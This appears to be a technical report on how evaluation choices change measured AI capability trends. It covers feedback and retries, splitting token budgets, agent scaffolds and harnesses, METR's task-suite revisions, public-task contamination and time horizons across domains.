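| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.27 | +12.7 | +16.0 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| HealthBench | 1.40 | +12.7 | +15.7 | +0.33 | +0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.71 | +9.3 | +25.2 | −0.47 | −0.07 |

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. It also increased the benefit of a larger token budget there, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Models kept finding new correct answers for about a dozen submissions, whereas on FrontierMath and HealthBench they made 90% of their gain within three. Successful runs on Humanity's Last Exam took slightly more submissions with feedback than without, so feedback seems to have kept models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

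In a regression that controlled for the task, feedback significantly raised the odds of eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam (by a factor of about 2.2) and SWE-Bench Pro (by a factor of about 1.3).

None of the τ values is evidence that resubmitting helps newer models more. With six models, τ would have to be about 0.87 or higher, or −0.87 or lower, to pass the usual 5% significance test. The negative values may simply reflect that newer models get more answers right the first time and so have less to gain. A model that already solves 80% of a benchmark can gain at most 20 points.

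Time horizons depend on the odds of success rather than on percentage points. In METR's success curve, multiplying the odds by m at every task length multiplies the horizon by m^(1/β). McFadyen and colleagues tested on the odds scale whether the effect of feedback changed from older to newer models. The effect shrank on SWE-Bench Pro, and on the other four benchmarks they could not distinguish the change from zero.

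The slope effect could still be sizeable. On TerminalBench, the benchmark closest to METR's tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 5% fall to a 60% rise in the odds multiplier over the ten months between the oldest and newest models. If this carried over to a time-horizon suite with β = 0.8, adding feedback could change a four-month doubling time to anywhere between 3.0 and 4.1 months.

Even a pure level effect distorts a trend if testers introduce the new rule partway through. Suppose a tester gives feedback to a new model but not to one released a year earlier, and feedback multiplies the odds by 2.2, as on Humanity's Last Exam. With β = 0.8, a true doubling time of four months would appear to be 2.7 months. Such changes can be hard to spot. Of the 61 published sources the researchers checked, 69% gave no token limit and 46% did not specify how many answers a model could submit.

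### One long run or ten short ones

A tester can also split a fixed budget across several independent runs and count the task as solved if any run succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the full budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead (tokens) | τ between release date and gain from splitting |
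|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M | −0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 | −0.47 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 | −0.47 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M | −0.33 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M | −0.73 |

Which option is better depends on how long a successful run takes. Let F(c) be the chance that a run solves the task within c steps. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, write the success rate of q independent runs of c steps, plus a last run with the r steps left over, as

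1 − (1 − F(c))^q × (1 − F(r))

One long run with the same total budget B succeeds with probability F(B). If every solution takes just over c steps, the short runs, which stop at c, all fail and the long run succeeds. If a run either succeeds by step c or never does, extra runs help but extra time doesn't. So no single cutoff is best for every model and task.

In a small experiment by Jain and Vedam, two models worked on seven software issues with a budget of 30 model calls. Restarting after call 16 raised the estimated success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 82.9% to 85.1%, but cut that of DeepSeek V4 Flash from about 69% to 26%, because many of DeepSeek's solutions came after call 16. Luna's gain came from a single failed run on one task, so only DeepSeek's loss is large enough to take seriously.

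On all five main benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into short runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A trend measured with many short runs would therefore tend to be flatter than one measured with long runs. The evidence is only suggestive, because all five correlations come from the same six models and even TerminalBench's narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold.

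More attempts also give a grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts a share f of incorrect answers, the probability that it accepts at least one of ten independent wrong answers is 1 − (1 − f)^10. At f = 5%, that is 40%. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers, a rate that could add only about half a percentage point over ten attempts.

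HealthBench's 28-point gain is more doubtful, because some of it is probably grading noise. The grader's scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where the pass mark in this analysis was 0.38. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because scores are too high about as often as they are too low. That is true of an average, but keeping the best of ten scores favours answers that the grader overrated.

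### What five tries would do to a time horizon

The usual measure of success with retries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With retries, the 50% horizon is the task length at which pass@k equals one half. That happens when a single attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−1/k), or 12.9% for five attempts. The new 50% horizon is thus the old 12.9% horizon. Putting this probability into METR's p-horizon formula shows that retries multiply the horizon by

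(2^(1/k) − 1)^(−1/β)

In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of 0.59. Five independent tries would make the 50% horizon about 25 times as long, or roughly 300 hours, though METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a 25-fold increase would equal about 20 months of progress.

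The same calculation gives a smaller factor for GPT-5. In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdo (2025) reported that METR measured GPT-5's horizon as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Its success curve was steeper than Opus 4.6's, with a β of 0.82, so five independent tries would lengthen its horizon about tenfold. Retries would then seem to change the trend's slope a lot, though the two models' horizons come from different versions of METR's suite, and Opus 4.6's β is especially uncertain because the suite has so few long tasks.

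Both factors are far too high, because attempts at the same task are not independent. The p in the formula is an average over tasks of similar length, and some of those tasks are much harder for the model than others. A failed first attempt is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give the formula for tasks with different success rates p_i:

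pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p_i)^k]

E stands for the average over tasks. Because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, its average is never lower than its value at the average p. The simple formula therefore overstates the benefit of retries whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

GPT-5's even split between tasks it always solved, never solved and sometimes solved, on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, shows by how much. If it solved the mixed third half the time, its single-attempt success rate would be 50%, and five attempts would raise it to

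1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − (1/2)^5) = 66%

If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 97%. Going from 50% to 66% nearly doubles the odds of success. If the odds rose by the same factor at every task length, GPT-5's horizon would become about 2.2 times as long, not ten times. The multiple could be larger for a weaker model, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a small gain in odds there covers a wide range of task lengths.

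The 66% is somewhat too low, because a model may be able to solve a task it has always failed. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task fails all six of METR's runs more than half the time. The thirds nonetheless imply a correlation of about 0.67 between two attempts at the same task. In March 2026 METR tried a version of its success curve that doesn't assume independence, but the setting it chose corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1.

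Submitting more answers within a run helps even less than making fresh attempts would. On FrontierMath with feedback, models' first submission was correct in 57% of runs, and they had found the right answer by the end in 65%. Two independent attempts, each with a 57% chance of success, would have found it 82% of the time.

The tasks a model almost never solves determine what happens after many retries. On a single task the model can solve at all, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. The average of that chance over a benchmark often shrinks only as a power law, k^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. Meir and colleagues note that α is commonly below 1. At α = 0.5, halving the remaining failures takes four times as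 many attempts. The amount by which retries lengthen a model's horizon therefore depends on the share of tasks barely within its abilities, and retries change the slope of a trend if that share differs between older and newer models.

### When nobody has the answer key

In most real work, nobody can tell a model immediately whether its answer is correct. This objection applies even to the runs without feedback, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a user who receives five answers has to choose one.

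The researchers therefore rescored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission alone. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models stuck with correct answers. That can be true only of the last submission, because the same runs gained 12.7 points between their first submission and their best. The comparison between long and short runs gave the same result under each scoring rule. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

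The objection is weaker in fields where users can readily check the work. A programmer can run tests, a mathematician can run a formal proof through a proof checker, and an attacker can see whether an exploit has opened a system. Oracle feedback is therefore fairly realistic for AISI's cyber tasks. It made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it is least realistic because someone who asks an expert-level question usually can't tell the model that its first six answers were wrong.

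METR's newer tests suggest that models are also weaker where nobody can check success automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could submit many answers to such tasks, but someone would still have to judge which was good, so a trend measured with retries and oracle feedback may overstate how well the same models can do them.

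## Scaffolds: the same models run with different agent software

A scaffold runs a model in a loop. In each cycle, it sends the model instructions, a list of tools and the history of the run so far. It reads the reply, carries out any action the model requests, such as running a command, and adds the result to the history. The scaffold shortens the history when it outgrows the model's context window. It also determines when the run ends.

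A weak scaffold can hide ability at any point in this cycle. The model may lack a tool it needs or write its requests in a form the scaffold can't read. Some of the worst losses come from poor memory management, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) illustrates. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

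The benchmark's official software discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed the setup to keep the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. A scaffold that makes a model repeat its thinking therefore lowers its score even more when the token budget is tight.

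### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026 METR switched from Vivaria, its in-house evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It also changed its task suite. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | 50% horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Inspect ÷ Vivaria |
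|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 59 | 1.05 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 |

METR then used paired t-tests, which compare a model's two scores on each task so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, but did not identify the cause. Average scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but only three of these differences were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

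Whether Inspect gives a faster or slower trend than Vivaria depends on which model the line starts from. A line through GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 alone gives a doubling time of 3.7 months in Vivaria and 3.35 months in Inspect, which is about 10% shorter. If the line starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the doubling time is longer in Inspect, at 4.1 months compared with 3.8 in Vivaria.

The doubling time fitted to all five models is 4.0 months in Vivaria and 3.4 in Inspect. But with so few points, the scatter in the last column of the table leaves a wide margin of error. If the Vivaria trend is taken as given, the 95% confidence interval for the Inspect doubling time runs from 2.8 to 4.5 months, which includes the Vivaria figure.

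METR also ran three of the models on its new task suite in both Vivaria and Inspect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon went from 56 minutes in Vivaria to 57 in Inspect, and GPT-4o's went from six minutes to five. o3's horizon was 3% longer in Inspect, though it had been 17% shorter there on the old tasks. METR attributes most of the changes in its published horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The switch to Inspect probably had little effect on METR's trend.

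### Three scaffolds on GAIA

METR compared two setups that one team had built for the same purpose. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three designs that differ much more. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of five models and three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

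The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one role divides the task, another carries out the parts, and a third reviews progress. In Planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

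| Model | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The faulty runs come from a software error that affected only the Anthropic models, mostly with the two more structured scaffolds. Starace treats the figures that exclude these runs as the corrected ones. But the error occurred when the agent failed to fetch a web page, which may happen more often on hard questions, so excluding the runs could inflate the structured scaffolds' scores. For Opus at Level 2, the scaffold effect is at least 14 points and perhaps as much as 28, the difference between 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

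If the change in Opus's odds of success carried over to METR's tasks, with β = 0.8 in the success curve, the model's time horizon would be 2.1 to 5.9 times as long. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that equals 5 to 11 months of progress.

Some of the effect may come from the tools rather than the loop. ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had web search, and it had no text editor. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor shared the same tools and improved Opus's odds over ReAct by almost the same amount. Better tools alone could explain Opus's result, but they can't explain why Gemini scored 86% at Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A separate planning step may help a model less if it already plans in its private reasoning.

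Starace predicted before collecting data that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The scaffold's effect differed significantly between models (p < 0.0001), but the predicted pattern appeared only at Level 1 and only after the faulty runs were excluded. In those results, the gap between scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, which already scored 83% with ReAct and had little room to improve. At Level 2, the gap was as large for Opus as for Haiku.

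Level 2 is the better guide for time horizons, because a model's 50% horizon depends on tasks near the limit of its ability, where it still has room to improve. The study shows that scaffold effects vary between models, which is necessary for scaffolds to change the slope of a trend. But the models in Starace's study are all fairly recent and differ mainly in size and developer, so it cannot show whether scaffold effects grow or shrink with release date.

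### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, now reports scores from two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every developer's models, and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For OpenAI's models, this means keeping the hidden reasoning between moves and compacting long conversations, the same two changes OpenAI had made.

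| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

The first row uses OpenAI's figures for the public games, with OpenAI's own version of the adapted setup. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's semi-private set, which it shows only to the models it tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The other Fable score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't name the harness. That score presumably came from the Provider Adapter, because it is so far above the Standard one.

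The choice of harness reverses the order of the two November models. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness and trails it by two on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the two-point difference may be noise. The differences in the last column show no steady trend over time, and the 100% ceiling limits how much the strongest models can gain.

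Mixing harnesses can distort a trend. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in eight weeks. With the Standard harness at both dates, the rise is 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that OpenAI had declared the start of the AGI era based on the higher GPT-6 score.

The harness also changed how much scores depended on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. A complete run also cost less with the adapter, at $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness.

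A scaffold built specifically for the benchmark can raise scores further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan their moves with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% on the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Part of that gain came from retries, in which the researchers used a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

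François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejects scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user of a developer's interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he acknowledged that allowing these settings could be unfair between developers, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

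### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

A trend measured with one fixed scaffold shows how much successive models improve with the same agent software. Using the best scaffold available at each date also includes progress in scaffolds, so the trend shows how much more a skilled user can get from AI. The two methods give different doubling times if the best scaffold's advantage over the fixed one changes over time.

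The advantage could grow because developers increasingly train models to work with particular memory features, which a generic scaffold lacks. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a scaffold that discards it tests them under unfamiliar conditions. But the advantage could shrink if newer models need less help. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games was 0.51% in March 2026. Eight months later, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the Standard harness.

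The scaffold can change when models pass a threshold, even when nobody knows how it affects the slope. On ARC-AGI-3, a model passed 95% in July with Zeng and colleagues' scaffold and in September with the Provider Adapter. No model in the table has passed 95% on the Standard harness. The July result comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones, so the difference in games doesn't explain the earlier date.

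Using a fixed scaffold takes less work and prevents testers from tuning more for some models than for others. Starace notes that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models they tested and did less for the rest. The trend will look too steep if the newest models always receive the most tuning, and it may look too flat if testers keep a scaffold they tuned for older models.

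Starace also cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which the ranking of models stayed stable even though their scores were hard to predict. That supports using a fixed scaffold for rankings, although ARC-AGI-3 is an exception to the stable ranking. A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable trend slope, because the slope depends on the gaps between models' scores.

The best available general-purpose scaffold is more relevant for forecasting when people will be able to use AI for some task, since serious users will not keep using a poor one. A fixed scaffold is better for judging whether the models themselves are improving faster. Testers can connect the two trends by running some older and newer models with both scaffolds, as METR did when it changed software. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold, which would show whether a result depends heavily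 on the scaffold used.

Much academic research tests outdated models, so it falls short of the frontier even before the choice of scaffold matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026) searched more than 112,000 papers and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. A trend drawn from such papers would rise about four points a year more slowly than the frontier.

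The size of the typical gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available give a testing date. Among the 746 papers that do and that test a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either more careful researchers also use newer models, or the audit assumed testing dates that were too late for many of the other papers, which would make their models look more outdated than they were.

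## Task selection: METR's successive task suites and other domains

METR replaced its task suite when it moved to Inspect in January 2026, and the new tasks changed the trend far more than the new software did. The time horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the original suite, TH1 (Time Horizon 1), and every 131 days on the new one, TH1.1.

### From 170 tasks to 228

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the instructions or human times of another 53. The new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the 2025 paper. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to score without doing the work. The other 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, stayed the same.

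Few tasks were left that the strongest models could fail, so METR also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the horizon estimates for the newest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

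METR retested 14 of its 33 models. Seven of them appear in its comparison of the two suites:

| Model | Released | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
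| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |

The older models' time horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend line became steeper. The last column gives each change in doublings, the unit of the trend line. GPT-4 1106's time horizon fell by only 4.9 minutes and GPT-5's rose by 76, but the fall is about twice as large in doublings.

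A least-squares fit to these seven models gives a doubling time of 174 days on TH1 and 138 days on TH1.1. This 21% fall is about the same as in METR's own fits, which used slightly different sets of models for the two suites, so the difference in models doesn't explain the steeper trend.

The two versions of GPT-4 account for about three-quarters of the change in slope. If they had kept their TH1 horizons, the doubling time for the seven models would have fallen only to 163 days. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore came from remeasuring two models from 2023, and little came from better results for recent models.

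Horizons of a few minutes are also especially hard to measure, since Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in that range barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans increases. They estimate that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Of the seven models, only GPT-4 1106 has a new horizon outside its old confidence interval, which ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

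The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days with the new suite. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it kept their old time horizons. The GPT-4 models fall near the middle of this longer trend, so their lower horizons bend the line without changing its overall slope much. A straight line fits the new data slightly less well.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them, but it considers TH1.1 the better suite overall. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it appears, because the interval measures how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and about two-thirds of TH1.1's tasks came from TH1.

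The revision from TH1 to TH1.1 moves the forecast date for a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from March 2028 to September 2027, if the trend continues from Opus 4.5's horizon.

### Public tasks and Claude Opus 4.6

Developers could train their models on any task that METR has published. In TH1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks are public: all five from RE-Bench, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and one of the 66 very short ones. Each public listing includes a request that developers not train on the task.

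In March 2026 METR recalculated its horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, and some went up. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. At 80% success the changes were generally larger, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

To find out why Opus 4.6's horizon fell so far, METR looked at the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not solved every time.

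| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which option does worse | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming contest problems in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
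| Repairing a model's embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 improved on five of the six tasks, and four of those five are RE-Bench tasks, which METR rates at eight hours each. Those four make up about an eighth of the suite's long tasks, so gains on them can raise the success curve considerably at long task lengths.

METR asked Anthropic about the results, and Anthropic replied that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimisation tasks, which gives some support to an explanation other than training on the tasks. METR considers the high scores legitimate and suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move a time horizon.

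The recalculation can't isolate the effect of tasks being public, because removing the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench and so also changes the kind of work in the suite. A better test would compare public and private tasks of the same kind and length.

The public tasks also made progress look faster. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of two months. On private tasks alone, the doubling time between the two models was between 3.7 and 6.5 months, assuming that dropping the public tasks changed Opus 4.5's horizon by no more than 10%. METR's usual doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, is within that range.

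Before the jump, in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March this forecast already felt much too conservative. But Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had few very long tasks, METR had guessed how long many of them take humans, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

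That interval shows how imprecise a single horizon estimate is. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from only about 80 families of similar tasks, and they differ in subject and messiness as well as length. If the tasks near eight hours happen to suit a model, its measured horizon rises. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of its statistical choices, and often a factor of two in either direction.

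### Longer and more open-ended tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had too few tasks that the strongest models would fail, the same problem AISI had without its token cap.

Adding longer tasks is difficult. METR wants tasks that can't easily be divided among people, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Three successful attempts at one 100-hour task would take 300 hours of skilled labour, about an eighth of the human time behind the 2025 suite.

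METR released a longer suite in November 2026, in the report by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, which drew on an MIT Technology Review article, the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

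Training methods are a likely reason. Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a promising research direction, since nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

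Open-ended tasks can change the slope of the trend even if models improve at coding and judgment equally fast. If the longest tasks in a suite are also the most open-ended, older models' horizons fall among the short, tidy tasks, and the open-ended ones hardly affect them. Newer models' horizons fall among the open-ended tasks and are shorter than they would be on tidy tasks of the same length, which flattens the trend. To separate the effect of length from that of open-endedness, a suite needs both tidy and open-ended tasks at every length.

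### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on existing benchmarks, many outside software, without running new tests on most of them.

METR first had to find a way of calculating a horizon from very little data. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, and one number cannot determine both the horizon h and the slope β of the success curve. For these benchmarks METR assumed that β was the same as on its own tasks, where doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then looked for the h that would produce the published score. For multiple-choice tests it also allowed for lucky guesses:

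P(success) = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log h − log t))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, so it is 1/4 for a question with four options.

| Field | Benchmarks | Source of human times | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Two experts' annotations | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Mathematics contests | MATH, Mock AIME | One researcher's own attempts; length of the exam | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months (Mock AIME about 3) |
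| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | One researcher's usual times on similar problems | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website | OSWorld, WebArena | Recorded demonstrations | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | Distance, at assumed speeds | Not comparable | About 20 months |

The horizon on METR's own tasks was about 100 minutes and doubled about every four months, which put them in the middle of the first group. None of the fields showed growth slower than exponential.

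Time horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding, but they have grown at nearly the same rate. The gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. METR also put computer use about two years behind. Inaccurate clicks may explain part of the gap, since they were involved in more than 75% of the failures that OSWorld's creators sampled on that benchmark.

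The time horizon for driving grew more slowly than in other domains, doubling every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows eightfold in five years, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. But the driving figure covers only Tesla's cars and relies on reports of how far they went before a driver took over. Drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, and METR believes that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

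#### Assumptions that change the slope

METR's shortcut for missing data can itself change a doubling time. If every task in a benchmark has the same length t, and the model's success rate is s, the success curve gives

log h = log t + (1/β) × log(s/(1 − s))

The growth of log h is therefore inversely proportional to β, and the doubling time is proportional to β. Assuming a β half as large as the true one would halve the estimated doubling time. Real benchmarks contain tasks of several lengths, so the error doesn't follow this ratio exactly, but METR saw it on LiveCodeBench, where success falls steeply with task length. When METR used its standard β there, the trend came out too steep.

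The human times matter just as much, and some are rough estimates. For LiveCodeBench, METR researcher Thomas Kwa assumed eight minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on his own practice for job interviews. For MATH, he solved problems until he had enough examples at each level of difficulty, and got 24 of 28 right.

On SWE-bench Verified, the time estimates were too short only for easy fixes, which made the trend steeper. METR used 3.9 minutes for the shortest category, while the geometric mean of the contractors' times was about 33 minutes. If a fix in the one-to-four-hour category takes two and a half hours, a model that advances from the shortest category to that one gains roughly 5.3 doublings by the annotators' times but only 2.2 by the contractors'.

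The annotated times thus make the same progress look about 2.4 times as fast. That would turn the 143-day doubling time of 2024 models on METR's tasks into about 59 days, close to the roughly 70 days measured on SWE-bench Verified. The close match may be luck, since human times were available for only six fixes. But the bias is large enough to explain the whole difference between the two measured doubling times.

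#### Where human time doesn't predict difficulty

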